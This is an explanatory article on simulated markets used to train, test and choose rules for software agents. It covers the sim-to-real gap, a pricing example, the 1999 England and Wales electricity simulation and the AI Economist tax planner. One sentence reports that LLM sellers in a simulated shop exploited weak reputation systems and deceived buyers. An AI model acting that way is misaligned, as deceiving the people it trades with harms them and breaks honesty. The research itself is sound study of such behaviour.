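# Simulated Markets and the Agents Trained in Them: How Built-In Assumptions Shape Behaviour

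## What a simulated market is and what its designer must assume

A simulated market is a computer program in which software agents buy, sell, bid or set prices under rules written by a designer. Researchers and firms build such programs to try out trading rules before they take effect, and to train or test software before it handles real money. The usual method is agent-based modelling, in which the researcher programs the individual participants and lets their dealings determine the price, instead of writing equations for supply, demand and the price at which they meet. Tesfatsion, who named the economic branch of the field in 1996, compares the work in *Agent-Based Computational Economics* (2022) to growing cultures in a Petri dish, in that the modeller sets every agent's starting state, including how it makes decisions, and from then on only watches.

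Unlike a biologist's bacteria, which have habits of their own, simulated traders have only the habits that somebody programmed or a programmed way of acquiring them. Each of these choices is an assumption, and an agent trained in the simulation learns to act as if it were true of markets.

The simplest reason to simulate a market before it opens is that there is no data yet. A new electricity auction, for example, has no past bids. Opening the market to see how it works can be expensive and hard to undo. In *Market Design Test Environments*, a 2006 conference paper on American electricity markets, Widergren, Sun and Tesfatsion recommend simulation so that officials need not test new rules on the actual power system.

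Existing markets have records, but only of what happened. Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019), in *ABIDES*, give the example of an order for a million IBM shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Nobody can both place the order at ten in the morning and not place it, then compare the two days. Their program, a simulated stock exchange, can run the same day with and without the order, giving every other trader the same random numbers each time. *Black-box model risk in finance* (2021) adds that a learning system can do its early training in such a program before it enters the real market.

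### One round of trading

A round with a learning agent has five stages. The agent observes something, such as the last price, then acts by posting an offer or a bid. The program clears the market by working out which offers match which bids and at what price, then pays the participants. Finally, the agent learns by adjusting its behaviour based on what it earned, and the next round begins.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error so that its policy earns more of a numerical reward. A very simple version keeps a score for each possible price, raises the score of a price that has earned a high reward, and charges high-scoring prices more often.

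ABIDES shows how much detail the early stages involve. Most of its participants are background agents, which make up the market around the agent being studied. A typical one wakes at intervals, cancels its unfilled orders and requests the last trade price from the exchange. It then receives a noisy reading of the real stock's historical price at that moment, combines this with its earlier estimate of the share's value, and trades in the expectation that the simulated price will move towards the updated estimate. The exchange matches each incoming order with the best price on the other side and, among equal prices, with the oldest order. The simulator holds every message in a queue to account for the sender's computing time and distance from the exchange. The background agents do not learn, but Byrd and colleagues built the program so that other researchers could add agents that do.

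### Six places where assumptions enter

To simulate a round of trading, a designer must choose the market rules. One such rule is to fill the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the oldest first. AMES, the electricity simulator that Widergren and colleagues describe, instead has a day-ahead market followed by a real-time market that settles the differences. It also computes prices with a simplified direct-current model of the grid, although real grids carry alternating current. The real operators in New England and the Midwest use the same simplification, so it reflects how those markets work despite misrepresenting the physics.

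The behaviour of the background agents is harder to get right, because real traders do not publish their strategies. Designers either script the agents or fit a model to past orders. *Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data as a World Agent* (2022) uses one such model to replace all the background agents. Their behaviour can affect which strategies are profitable. Byrd and colleagues put a single large buyer among 100 of their scripted agents. When it bought 0.3 times the shares on offer near the best price, it made 2,633 dollars on average; at 1.9 times, it made 12,502 dollars, although its profit per share fell from 2.14 to 1.60 dollars. They were studying how large orders move prices and did not train any agents, but an agent rewarded for total profit in that simulation would have had good reason to learn to buy in large quantities. Nobody could tell from the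 simulation alone whether that strategy would also work in real stock markets or only among 100 traders with one script.

The designer must also decide what each participant knows. In the simulated online shop of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), where large language models (LLMs) act as both buyers and sellers, sellers see a product's true quality, while buyers see only the advertisement and the seller's reputation. In ABIDES, a table of message delays determines how old each trader's news is when it arrives.

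The designer must choose what each agent is rewarded for, even when the choice seems obvious. Traders in AMES pursue profit, which few would dispute. But a simulated household rewarded only for a low bill would learn to go without power, so Widergren and colleagues needed a measure that combines the type of household, its past spending on power relative to income, and the level of service it gets.

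To judge whether the market as a whole did well, a designer also needs a welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's outcomes into one score. It is usually built from surpluses. A buyer's surplus is the good's value to the buyer minus the price, a seller's is the price minus the cost, and the simplest welfare function adds them up. The operator in AMES maximises a sum of this kind, total net benefits, when it schedules power. The price cancels out of the sum because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays, so a designer who uses it treats who gets the gains as irrelevant. The sum measures only efficiency, whereas Tesfatsion wants a market design to produce outcomes that are efficient, fair and orderly even when participants try to game it.

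Finally, the designer must choose a learning procedure. AMES traders used an RL method that its inventors based on experiments with human subjects, and Widergren and colleagues planned to rerun the market with other methods to test the design. Tesfatsion's list of methods ranges from simple reaction to past payoffs, through methods that anticipate later consequences, to genetic algorithms that evolve strategies. Two agents with the same reward in the same market can learn different policies because only one of them looks ahead. Another option is self-play, in which an agent's opponents are copies of itself. The designer then doesn't have to script any rivals, but the agent never meets one with habits different from its own.

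Byrd and colleagues cite the economist Daniel Friedman for an old objection to simulated markets, that the researcher must supply the traders' strategies from outside. Learning agents work out their own strategies, but the results depend on the reward and the learning procedure, both of which the designer supplies. The objection therefore does not seem fully answered, although *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) treats it as answered because agents in newer simulators adapt as they go. The same paper acknowledges that it can be difficult to show rigorously that a simulated market is an adequate substitute for the real one.

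### A seller trained on the wrong buyers

An example shows how one of these choices affects the price. A seller can supply a good at a cost of 4, every buyer will pay up to 10, and a rival charges 7.

Suppose the designer scripts buyers who take the first offer they can afford, and the program always shows them this seller first. The seller then makes a sale at any price up to 10, and its profit per buyer is the price minus 4. Both RL and simple arithmetic lead to a price of 10 and a profit of 6, whatever the rival charges.

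If buyers compare prices, they all go to the rival, and a seller using that policy earns nothing. If the designer had trained the same seller on these buyers, it would have charged just under 7 and earned almost 3. The learning worked correctly in both cases.

Real buyers are presumably a mixture. Suppose a share *q* take the first offer and the rest compare. A price of 10 then earns 6*q* per buyer on average, while a price just under 7 sells to everybody and earns almost 3, so the high price is better whenever *q* is above one half. A designer who guesses that *q* is 0.9 when it is really 0.6 overstates the profit (5.4 instead of 3.6) but still chooses the right price. Guessing 0.55 when the truth is 0.45 is much closer but leads to the wrong price, although the mistake costs only 0.3 per buyer because *q* is close to one half. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*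 (2025) makes the general point that, where chance plays a part, a simulator that predicts more accurately does not necessarily produce a policy that performs better in reality. The designer needs a simulator whose best policy is also the best one outside it.

The rival in this example is also a background agent, and it charges 7 whatever happens. If it had the same cost of 4 and could respond, it would undercut in turn. If all buyers compare prices, the only stable price is 4, where neither seller gains by changing its own price alone. This is the Nash price, which studies of pricing agents use as their competitive benchmark. On a price index, the Nash price scores 0 and the price that a monopolist or a cartel would charge scores 1. Here the monopoly price is 10, so a price of 7 scores 0.5. A profit index applies the same scale to profits.

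The example also shows that the welfare function, a plain sum of the two surpluses, does not measure how they are divided. Welfare is 6 whether the sale is at 10, which gives the seller a surplus of 6 and the buyer nothing, or at 7, which gives each of them 3.

### The gap between the simulation and the real market

In symbols, let *M* be the simulated market and let $J_M(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect to collect in it:

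$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_M\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy $\pi^*$ that maximises $J_M$. The owner then uses $\pi^*$ in a different market, *M′*, where it earns $J_{M'}(\pi^*)$, but the maximisation does not take *M′* into account.

The difference between the two performances is the sim-to-real gap. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, write it as $G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$, where $\psi$ is any measure of performance, computed the same way in simulation (*s*) and in reality (*r*). For the seller trained on first-offer buyers, the gap is 6 − 0 = 6. This is larger than the profit lost to the wrong assumption, because the seller could have earned at most almost 3 among comparing buyers. The gap can also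 be zero when a wrong assumption reduces profit. If the seller trained on comparing buyers enters a market of first-offer buyers, it earns almost 3, exactly as the simulation predicted, although it could have earned 6.

Real results also tend to be worse than simulated ones. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this happens with robots, and the same reasoning applies to markets. Suppose two prices each truly earn 3, and a simulator misjudges each of them, independently, by 1 up or 1 down with equal chance. The designer picks whichever looks better. The higher estimate is 4 three times out of four and 2 the rest of the time, so it averages 3.5, but the chosen price still earns 3. Even if the simulator's errors average zero, choosing the best-looking option favours overestimates. The proof that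 Muratore and colleagues give assumes that the real system comes from the same range of possibilities as the simulated ones, which is optimistic for a market that has not opened.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply a classification from robotics to agents built on large language models. It divides the gap according to where the simulated and real environments differ. An observation gap means the agent receives different inputs. In their worked example of this type, GPT-5's rate of faulty calls to software tools was 13.5 per cent when users wrote in English and 28.5 per cent when they wrote in Chinese, largely because the model filled in values in the user's language where the software expected English. In a market, a seller that saw every rival's price during training might later see only a few.

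An action gap is a difference between the simulation and real use in which actions are available or how they are executed. For example, an order that took effect at once in the simulation may reach the real exchange late. A transition gap occurs when the same action in the same situation leads to a different result. For example, a tool-using agent's request might time out in real use. A reward gap occurs when the training score leaves out something that matters in use, such as fees or delays.

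In the pricing example, the gap lies entirely in the transition. The seller sees the same rival, sets the same price and calculates profit the same way, but buyers respond differently. The transition is likely to cause much of the trouble in markets because it includes everyone else's behaviour. For tool-using agents, Liu and colleagues say the transition mismatch is often the most severe, but elsewhere they report that disturbed reward conditions hurt performance most. Their paper is a research agenda and tabulates results only for the observation gap.

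The division also covers only four of the designer's six choices: rules, background agents, information and reward. The learning procedure belongs to neither market, but it affects which policy the search produces. The welfare function matters only once somebody judges the outcome for everyone or trains an agent to improve it.

### Training an agent, testing one and choosing rules

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Human Behavior Simulation*, distinguish simulations used to explain behaviour from those used as an environment for decisions. Looking at a simulated market's final output helps show which kind it is.

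Sometimes the simulation produces a trained policy, as with the seller above, and a wrong assumption in the simulation then affects how the policy behaves outside it. Pricing agents, sales models trained on simulated customers, and most bidding and trading agents are trained policies of this kind.

Some simulated markets are used to test agents that have already been trained. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a marketplace where users' agents sell to one another. One language model runs all 100 agents for 30 simulated days. The researchers then hand 20 of the agents to the model under test, leave the other 80 as they were, and record safety failures. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), language models trade in a double auction, a market in which both buyers and sellers post offers, and prices settle towards the competitive level less well than they do among human traders. Magentic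 Marketplace also tests an agentic market, in which AI agents search, negotiate and pay on behalf of people or firms. A wrong assumption in such a test does not alter the model, but it can make the conclusion wrong. The test then lacks construct validity, which means that the simulation does not contain the thing its conclusion names. For example, researchers cannot conclude that a model holds out against greedy sellers if the simulation had none.

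Simulated markets can also be used to choose rules for real ones. AMES and the 1999 simulation of the electricity market of England and Wales had this purpose. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* compares two ways of policing sellers, and finds that its language-model sellers exploit weaknesses in a reputation system and deceive less when the market enforces warrants. Agents may learn inside such a simulation, as they do in the simulated economy from which researchers derived a tax policy, but nobody uses the simulated traders or workers outside it. Instead, somebody chooses a rule by watching how the simulated agents behave, and the rule is then applied to people in the real market.

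## An electricity market simulated before it opened: England and Wales, 1999 to 2001

In 1998 the electricity regulator for England and Wales proposed new rules for how power stations sold their output. Officials expected the change to lower prices. Two researchers at London Business School simulated the new market in 1999, before it opened, and prices rose in their simulation.

The existing rules dated from 1990, when the government broke up the state-owned generating board. Two of its successors, National Power and PowerGen, began with 50 and 30 per cent of the industry's capacity (Evans and Green, 2003, *Why Did British Electricity Prices Fall after 1998?*). Nearly all electricity had to pass through a daily auction called the Pool. Generators submitted bids, and for each half-hour the Pool calculated a system marginal price, roughly the bid of the most expensive station needed to meet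 demand. Every scheduled station received that price whatever it had bid, an arrangement known as uniform pricing.

The regulator argued that uniform pricing made it easier for large generators to exploit their size. A firm could bid low for most of its stations to guarantee that they ran, and use a few high bids to set the price for the whole market. Under the New Electricity Trading Arrangements (NETA), which replaced the Pool on 27 March 2001, generators sold directly to the companies that supplied households and businesses. Each sale had its own price, so a generator received only what it bid, an arrangement known as pay-as-bid pricing. Bower and Bunn (1999), in *A Model-Based Comparison of Pool and Bilateral Market Mechanisms for Electricity Trading*, describe a strong belief behind the reform that wholesale prices would fall by around 10 per cent. They add that the regulator had considered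 pay-as-bid in 1994 and concluded that it could raise prices in the longer term.

Generators can change their bids when the pricing rule changes, so pay-as-bid may save buyers little even though they no longer pay the top price for every unit. Suppose meeting demand requires a nuclear station, which costs £1 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to run, and a coal station, which costs £12 and bids £12. Under uniform pricing, the nuclear station can bid zero and still receive £12. Under pay-as-bid, a bid of zero earns nothing, so its owner has to guess the coal station's bid and bid just below it. A good guess saves buyers almost nothing, and a guess that is too high may leave the nuclear station idle while a more expensive one runs. The effect on prices therefore depends on how generators learn to bid.

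### How the simulation worked

Bower and Bunn created one agent for each generating firm operating in 1998 and gave it that firm's actual power stations, with estimates of their capacity, reliability and running cost. Nuclear stations cost £1 per MWh to run, gas stations about £8 and coal stations roughly £11 to £20. Nuclear and most gas stations were baseload plant, which runs almost continuously. Coal stations were mostly mid-merit plant, which runs when demand is higher. National Power, PowerGen and a third firm, Eastern, owned nearly all the coal stations.

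Every simulated day had the demand of a typical winter day, rising from 35,000 megawatts (MW) at night to 46,000 MW in the late afternoon. Available capacity was about 51,300 MW. Buyers did not bid, and the model instead reduced demand by 25 MW for every pound the price rose above £75.

Each morning an agent set a price for each of its stations. In two of the four designs this was a single price for the day, as in the Pool, and in the other two it was a separate price for each hour, as in the planned market. The program ranked the bids for each hour from cheapest to dearest and accepted them until it had met demand. It then paid either the uniform price or each station's own bid. The agent chose its next prices by going through these rules in order:

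1. If the firm sold less than its target share of its capacity, it cut the price of every station by a random percentage.
2. If one station sold for less than the firm's others, it raised that station's price to the firm's next highest bid.
3. If the firm's total profit did not rise, it moved the price of every station up or down by a random percentage.
4. If the firm met its target and its profit rose, it repeated the previous day's decision.

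The random changes were at most 10 per cent. Bids had to be between zero and £1,000, and a firm had to bid more for its expensive stations than for its cheap ones. An agent had records of its own costs, sales and profits for the previous two days, but no information about its rivals or the state of the market.

The target in the first rule represented forward contracts. A generator that has already sold most of its output at a fixed price gains little from a higher auction price and mainly needs its stations to run. Bower and Bunn set the target at 100 per cent for nuclear operators, independent gas generators and the interconnectors that brought in power from France and Scotland, and at 60 per cent for the three large firms.

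They ran each design for 750 trading days and took prices from the last 250. Demand, costs, starting conditions and random numbers were the same in all four runs, so any difference in price came from the trading rules.

### Why simulated prices rose

Prices were lowest with daily bids and uniform pricing, the design closest to the Pool, and highest with hourly bids and pay-as-bid pricing, the design closest to NETA. Bower and Bunn published the same ranking the following year in a journal article, *Model-Based Comparisons of Pool and Bilateral Markets for Electricity* (2000).

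The 1999 paper shows market prices only in a chart, but it tabulates each group's average bid, weighted by sales, at the quietest and busiest hours. Its table has eight headings but only six figures per row. A daily bid is the same at both hours, so the first two figures presumably belong to the two daily designs.

| Average bid, to the nearest £ per MWh | Daily, uniform | Daily, pay-as-bid | Hourly, uniform (quiet / busy) | Hourly, pay-as-bid (quiet / busy) |
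|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 2 | 103 | 1 / 4 | 32 / 223 |
| Independent gas | 4 | 100 | 2 / 5 | 30 / 229 |
| Interconnectors | 0 | 97 | 7 / 6 | 28 / 231 |
| National Power | 12 | 103 | 5 / 164 | 31 / 257 |
| PowerGen | 10 | 104 | 0 / 74 | 33 / 264 |
| Eastern | 21 | 106 | 3 / 6 | 29 / 359 |

These averages match what the generators received only under pay-as-bid, because under uniform pricing a station that bids £2 still gets the market price. The hourly pay-as-bid design was cheaper than the daily one at the quietest hour, at about £30 against £100, so its place at the top of the ranking depends on the busier hours. Bids of £223 to £359 look far too high against the real Pool price, which averaged £25.96 in 1997/98, even though an annual average isn't comparable with a winter peak. Bower and Bunn based their argument on the ranking.

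They attribute this to how the baseload firms bid. Under uniform pricing, these firms bid near zero and always run, leaving the large firms to compete for the remaining demand. Under pay-as-bid, they have to bid close to the market price to make money. Sometimes they bid too high and lose sales to coal stations, so the large firms face less competition and can charge more. The switch to pay-as-bid raised the three large firms' combined share of output from 52.1 to 54.9 per cent in the daily designs and from 51.4 to 52.5 per cent in the hourly designs.

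Hourly bidding had a separate effect because it let firms bid high only when demand was high. With a single price for the day, a firm that bid high for the evening peak could lose sales during the rest of the day. Bower and Bunn suggest that hourly bidding also makes it easier for firms to collude tacitly, keeping prices high without any agreement. They link the high peak prices to households, which use proportionately more electricity at busy times and hardly respond to its price.

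That may be true of real customers, but it can hardly explain the simulated prices, because simulated demand fell by the same 25 MW per pound at every hour. A shortage of spare capacity seems a better explanation. The paper lists stations for National Power with about 13,900 MW available. At the quietest hour, the other firms could meet all 35,000 MW of demand. At the busiest hour, they had only about 37,400 MW to meet 46,000 MW, so buyers needed National Power. The same was true of PowerGen. In the hourly uniform design, National Power's average bid rose from about £5 at the quietest hour to £164 at the busiest.

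### Assumptions that could have produced the ranking

Bower and Bunn write that the agents, not the modeller, developed the bidding strategies. They cite as evidence of the model's realism that baseload stations learned to bid near zero under uniform pricing, as they did in the real Pool, without being programmed to. But an agent with a 100 per cent target cuts all its prices whenever any of its capacity goes unsold, and under uniform pricing these cuts cost it almost nothing as long as another firm sets the price. Bids near zero were therefore a likely result of the target, and are weak evidence that the agents would behave realistically under new rules.

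The second bidding rule may have favoured higher prices under pay-as-bid. It makes a firm whose stations sell at different prices raise its lower bids towards the higher ones. In the hourly uniform design, all stations running in a given hour sell at one price, so the rule has little effect. A profit-seeking firm would probably also raise its low bids under pay-as-bid, so the rule isn't unreasonable. However, it helps firms with many stations. Bower and Bunn intended this because such firms have more chances to experiment. They report no run without the rule, so its contribution to the ranking is unknown.

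Real generators also knew more than the agents did. The Pool released extensive information about bids, so a nuclear operator that had watched coal stations bid for years would presumably overshoot less often than an agent that saw only its own results. Better information might also have helped the large firms collude. Bower and Bunn gave agents the same limited information in every design to isolate the effect of the pricing and bidding rules.

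The 60 per cent target was an estimate, because contract data were commercially sensitive. When Bower and Bunn tried targets from 30 to 60 per cent for the large firms, lower targets gave higher prices. The price level therefore depended on a number that only the firms knew. Bower and Bunn also kept the targets fixed when comparing the four designs, although generators facing different risks under NETA might have sold more or less of their output in advance.

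Peak prices could rise as far as they did because Bower and Bunn assumed that demand would fall by only 25 MW for each £1 rise in price. An earlier study by Richard Green had assumed a fall of 500 MW. At Green's rate, a price £20 above the £75 threshold would remove 10,000 MW of demand, and bids above £200 would have no buyers. Bower and Bunn's figure had better evidence behind it, since estimates for large industrial customers implied a fall of roughly 15 to 45 MW per pound at the peak.

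The simulation also left out NETA's balancing market, in which the grid operator buys and sells power to match supply with demand shortly before delivery. It covered a short-term auction, and Bower and Bunn acknowledged that generators and suppliers might ignore this auction in favour of private forward contracts.

Using the same assumptions in all four runs protects the comparison only from errors that affect every design equally. For example, a baseload agent's ignorance of its rivals matters little under uniform pricing, where it can safely bid zero, but a great deal under pay-as-bid.

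### A more detailed model of the new market

In early 2000, a large electricity company's concerns about the reform prompted a second study. In *Agent-based Simulation*, Bunn and Oliveira (2001) modelled 24 generating companies, which owned 80 plants and sold electricity to 13 suppliers. The suppliers were now agents that made their own bids and their own errors in forecasting demand. Companies traded first in a power exchange and then in a balancing market. Those whose deliveries or purchases differed from their contracts then paid for the difference. The model also limited how often each type of station could start and stop in a day.

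The agents learned in a more systematic way too. Each one chose among ten ranges of mark-up on earlier prices. For each mark-up it kept a running estimate of the daily profit and of the share of bids accepted, multiplied the two, and ranked the mark-ups by the result. With the settings that Bunn and Oliveira used, the weight of a mark-up fell by a factor of four with each step down the ranking:

$$\Pr(\text{rank } k) \propto 4^{-(k-1)}$$

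An agent chose its best mark-up about 75 per cent of the time, the next best 19 per cent and the third 5 per cent. It never stopped experimenting, and each new result counted for half of the updated estimate, so it could react quickly when rivals changed their behaviour.

After 200 simulated winter days, the power exchange price was between £14.50 and £29.50 in 22 of the 24 hours. In the two busiest hours it was £319 and £509, although it cost about £16 to run the most expensive station needed. Bunn and Oliveira concluded that when generators use more than about 85 per cent of capacity, only the regulator can stop prices from rising without limit.

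The way the agents set prices probably contributed to this. They learned mark-ups on the previous day's price, with no ceiling on the resulting price. In the exchange, suppliers could not bid less than 95 per cent of the previous day's price. They were therefore active participants but could not refuse to pay, and they kept buying at £509 even though the retail price was fixed at £80. Bunn and Oliveira left these two hours out of further analysis because prices had not reached an equilibrium.

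For the other hours, they write that simulated prices were close to those of NETA's early months. This is more encouraging, but in most of these hours the price was within 20 per cent of the running cost of the most expensive station needed, so good estimates of fuel costs would have produced much of the match without any learning.

The model was less accurate about how much electricity suppliers would buy in advance. In the simulation, suppliers made more profit per unit when they all contracted for only 85 per cent of expected demand, because this lowered the exchange price. Bunn and Oliveira say the result surprised the industry. In reality, according to Evans and Green, companies generally entered the balancing period with a surplus of power, because they feared having to buy at volatile balancing prices. Bunn and Oliveira had imposed the same contracting level on every supplier, so no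 agent had to decide whether to run short while its competitors did not. They mention that they would have liked the agents to learn how much to contract for.

They also left out the transmission network and companies that owned both power stations and supply businesses, and reduced continuous trading to one auction in each market. Most importantly for the original forecast, they simulated only NETA and not the Pool, so they could not tell whether the new rules raised or lowered prices. *Evaluating individual market power in electricity markets via agent-based simulation* (Bunn and Oliveira, 2003) later adapted the model for a Competition Commission inquiry into whether two generators could profitably push prices up.

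### What happened to prices

By January 2003 wholesale prices were 40 per cent lower than when the regulator first suggested the reform, but the industry had also changed. National Power and PowerGen each agreed to sell 4,000 MW of plant to win approval for acquisitions, and both then sold more voluntarily. Other companies had built new stations. Evans and Green measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. It halved from about 0.16 in 1997/98 to 0.08 in 2001/02, which is equivalent to going from about six equal-sized firms to twelve.

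To separate these causes, Evans and Green took monthly prices from April 1996 to September 2002 and calculated how far each exceeded the cost of generation, as a fraction of the price. They then estimated how much this margin depended on concentration, spare capacity and a variable that switched from zero to one when NETA began to have an effect. Their results depended on when they assumed that effect began.

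| Assumed start of NETA's effect | Lower concentration | More spare capacity | NETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001, when trading began | −£6.31 | −£1.36 | no significant effect |
| October 2000, six months earlier | −£0.71 | −£1.08 | −£4.00 |

These are changes in the system marginal price per MWh, or in the exchange price that succeeded it. Margins visibly dropped in October 2000, although April 2001 seems the natural date for NETA's effect to start, since electricity cannot be stored and a rule that applies in April should not affect the price in March. Evans and Green suggest an explanation in which NETA lowered prices before it began. Generators may have been colluding tacitly, and a firm holds back from undercutting its rivals only if it expects high prices to last. With the Pool about to close, there was little future profit left to protect.

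They leaned towards this explanation in 2003 because it fitted the data better. But there is a rival explanation for the same month. National Power and PowerGen had reason to keep prices high while they were selling power stations, and they completed their sales in October 2000. A variable that switches on that month cannot separate the effect of the sales ending from the effect of NETA approaching.

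Evans and Green (2005), in a later paper also titled *Why Did British Electricity Prices Fall after 1998?*, used a model of generators' bidding to simulate prices from April 1997 to March 2004. The relationship between simulated and actual prices did not change over the period, so they conclude that the lower concentration produced by sales of power plants had reduced prices significantly and that the new trading rules had not.

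Bower studied the question again in 2002. According to Evans and Green, that study found that sales of coal plant had a large effect and that NETA seemed to have raised the system marginal price. The full price buyers paid fell, because NETA had also abolished the Pool's separate payments to generators for keeping capacity available. The 1999 simulation did not include those payments.

### Why the forecast is hard to judge

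Bower and Bunn had forecast what would happen if only the trading rules changed. Let $P(r, s)$ be the price under rules $r$ when the industry is in state $s$, which includes the owners of the power stations, the spare capacity and the cost of fuel. Their forecast was

$$P(\text{new}, 1998) > P(\text{old}, 1998)$$

What people could observe was that $P(\text{new}, 2002)$ was lower than $P(\text{old}, 1998)$. That difference has two parts:

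$$\big[P(\text{new}, 2002) - P(\text{old}, 2002)\big] + \big[P(\text{old}, 2002) - P(\text{old}, 1998)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the rules and the second is the effect of everything else. Nobody observed $P(\text{old}, 2002)$, because the Pool had closed. Prices could have fallen by 40 per cent even if the new rules pushed them up, as long as the sales of power stations pushed them down by more. So the fall does not show that officials were right to expect the rules to lower prices.

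Evans and Green's studies in effect estimate the missing price, but even a perfect estimate would give only the effect of NETA in an industry of many smaller firms. Bower and Bunn simulated an industry in which buyers could not meet peak demand without National Power or PowerGen. The rules might have raised prices in that industry and made no difference in the later one. The 2005 result still counts against a large price rise like the simulated one, and equally against the official expectation if that was for the trading rules alone to lower prices.

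Bower and Bunn warned of this problem in May 1999. At the same time as the reform, the regulator was forcing the large generators to sell power plants, new companies were adding capacity, and the retail market was opening to competition. They wrote that prices could therefore fall despite the reform, and that afterwards "it will be difficult to identify which changes have had a beneficial effect."

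### An equilibrium analysis with the opposite result

High energy prices have since revived the debate about pay-as-bid, and recent theory contradicts the 1999 ranking. Rottner (2026), in *Watt's better?*, calculates how profit-maximising generators would bid under each pricing rule, and finds that peak prices are lower under pay-as-bid.

This is because a generator gains more under uniform pricing from raising the bid on its last unit, the one it sells only when demand is at its maximum. The higher bid raises the price of everything else the generator sells at that moment, so the incentive to bid high is strongest at the peak. Under pay-as-bid, a higher bid raises the price of that one unit only and risks losing the sale, so the generator bids the unit at cost. In a simplified version of the model with rough figures for Germany, pay-as-bid lowers peak prices by 13 per cent and raises consumers'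 surplus by 1.2 per cent.

Rottner criticises simulations in which agents learn to bid, citing a 2001 article by Bower and Bunn among others, because they give results only for particular costs and levels of demand, and it is unclear whether those results hold elsewhere. An equation makes it easier to see what a result depends on, but it also requires assumptions. Rottner assumes that all the producers are identical, so there are no small gas companies competing with a large owner of coal stations. The producers also behave as if they met only once, which rules out the tacit collusion that Evans and Green suspected in the Pool. They know one another's costs and bid optimally, so they do not price themselves out of the market by mistake. In Bower and Bunn's simulation, such mistakes by baseload firms were one of the two reasons why pay-as-bid raised prices.

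## A tax policy learned in a simulated economy: how a definition of fairness decides the result

Tax systems are harder to compare than Bower and Bunn's simulated electricity markets, which could be compared by price. A tax can make incomes more equal while discouraging people from earning, so somebody has to decide how much lost income to accept for more equality. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) wrote that decision into a formula and trained a program to set the tax rates that maximise the result. Most of the team worked at Salesforce, an American software company. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) published a revised account, also titled *The AI Economist*, in a journal.

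### An economy of four workers

The simulated economy is a grid on which workers gather wood and stone, sell them to one another and build houses. The first experiments had four workers. A house takes one unit of wood and one of stone, and earns its builder 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 or 22.2 coins, depending on the builder's skill. The designers assigned these skills, and the workers cannot improve them. The coins come from an economy outside the simulation, so building more houses does not change what each one earns.

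A worker's reward, or utility, is the value of its coins minus its effort:

$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - L$$

Here *C* is the number of coins a worker owns, *L* is its total effort so far, and $\eta$ determines how quickly extra coins lose value as the worker gets richer. In an intermediate version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) set $\eta$ at 0.23 for every worker. Building a house required ten times as much effort as taking one step.

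Without taxes, the least skilled workers learned to gather materials and sell them, and the most skilled one bought materials and built houses. Nobody programmed these roles, and the preprint presents them as evidence that the simulation is sound. But specialisation was to be expected when some workers were paid twice as much per house as others.

A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner acting as the government sets a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets. Each rate applies only to the part of a worker's income that falls in that bracket. The bracket boundaries come from the American federal income tax, with one coin standing for 1,000 dollars. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner's inputs include what workers own and earn, but not their skill or effort.

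### Training the workers and the planner together

The workers and the planner both learn by reinforcement learning, at what the papers call two levels. At the inner level, workers change their behaviour to get more utility under the current tax. At the outer level, the planner changes the tax to get a higher score for the whole economy.

The two levels can easily disrupt each other. If the planner raises a rate, workers who learned their habits under the old one may do badly for a while, and the planner may then reject a tax that would have worked once they had adapted. Workers who lose most of their early earnings to tax can also learn to do nothing. The team therefore introduced the difficulties gradually:

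1. Workers practised without taxes while the cost of effort rose to its full level.
2. Taxes began with a ceiling of 10 per cent, which then rose to 100 per cent.
3. The planner at first chose rates largely at random, so that workers learned to respond to many different taxes.
4. As the randomness decreased, the planner began to favour rates that raised its score, and the workers continued to adapt.

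Zheng and colleagues found that the planner failed to improve its score when it started optimising too early, partly because poorly trained workers gave it misleading results.

### What the score rewards

The planner's main score is equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins that the workers own. Equality is 1 minus *N*/(*N* − 1) times the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, where *N* is the number of workers. It is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. With $x_i$ for the coins of worker *i*, the Gini coefficient is

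$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2N\sum_i x_i}$$

The double sum counts every pair of workers twice. Multiplying equality by the total therefore cancels the 2, the *N* and the total in the denominator, which leaves

$$\text{score} = \sum_i x_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|$$

The score is total income minus 1/(*N* − 1) times the sum of the income gaps between every pair of workers, where *N* is the number of workers. Three small economies show how this score compares with other definitions of a good outcome.

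| Incomes | Total income | Sum of pairwise gaps | Equality times productivity | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 9, 20, 40 | 69 | 62 | 38 | 9 |
| 5, 5, 60 | 70 | 110 | 15 | 5 |

A planner that maximises total income would choose the third economy. One that maximises equality times productivity would choose the second, and one that considers only the poorest person would choose the first. Their choices could differ in this way even if all three were equally good at optimising. The designer of a simulated shop must similarly choose whether to count only the buyers' surplus or total welfare.

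The product is also a weighted sum of the workers' incomes. If the workers are ranked from poorest to richest, the *k*-th poorest worker's income has a weight of 2(*N* − *k*)/(*N* − 1). With three workers the weights are 2, 1 and 0, so the second economy scores 2 × 9 + 20 = 38. Raising the richest worker's income from 40 to 80 would leave the score at 38, because that income has no weight. The richest worker's earnings raise the planner's score only if tax or trade passes some of them to the other workers. The score also ignores effort, which lowers the workers' own reward.

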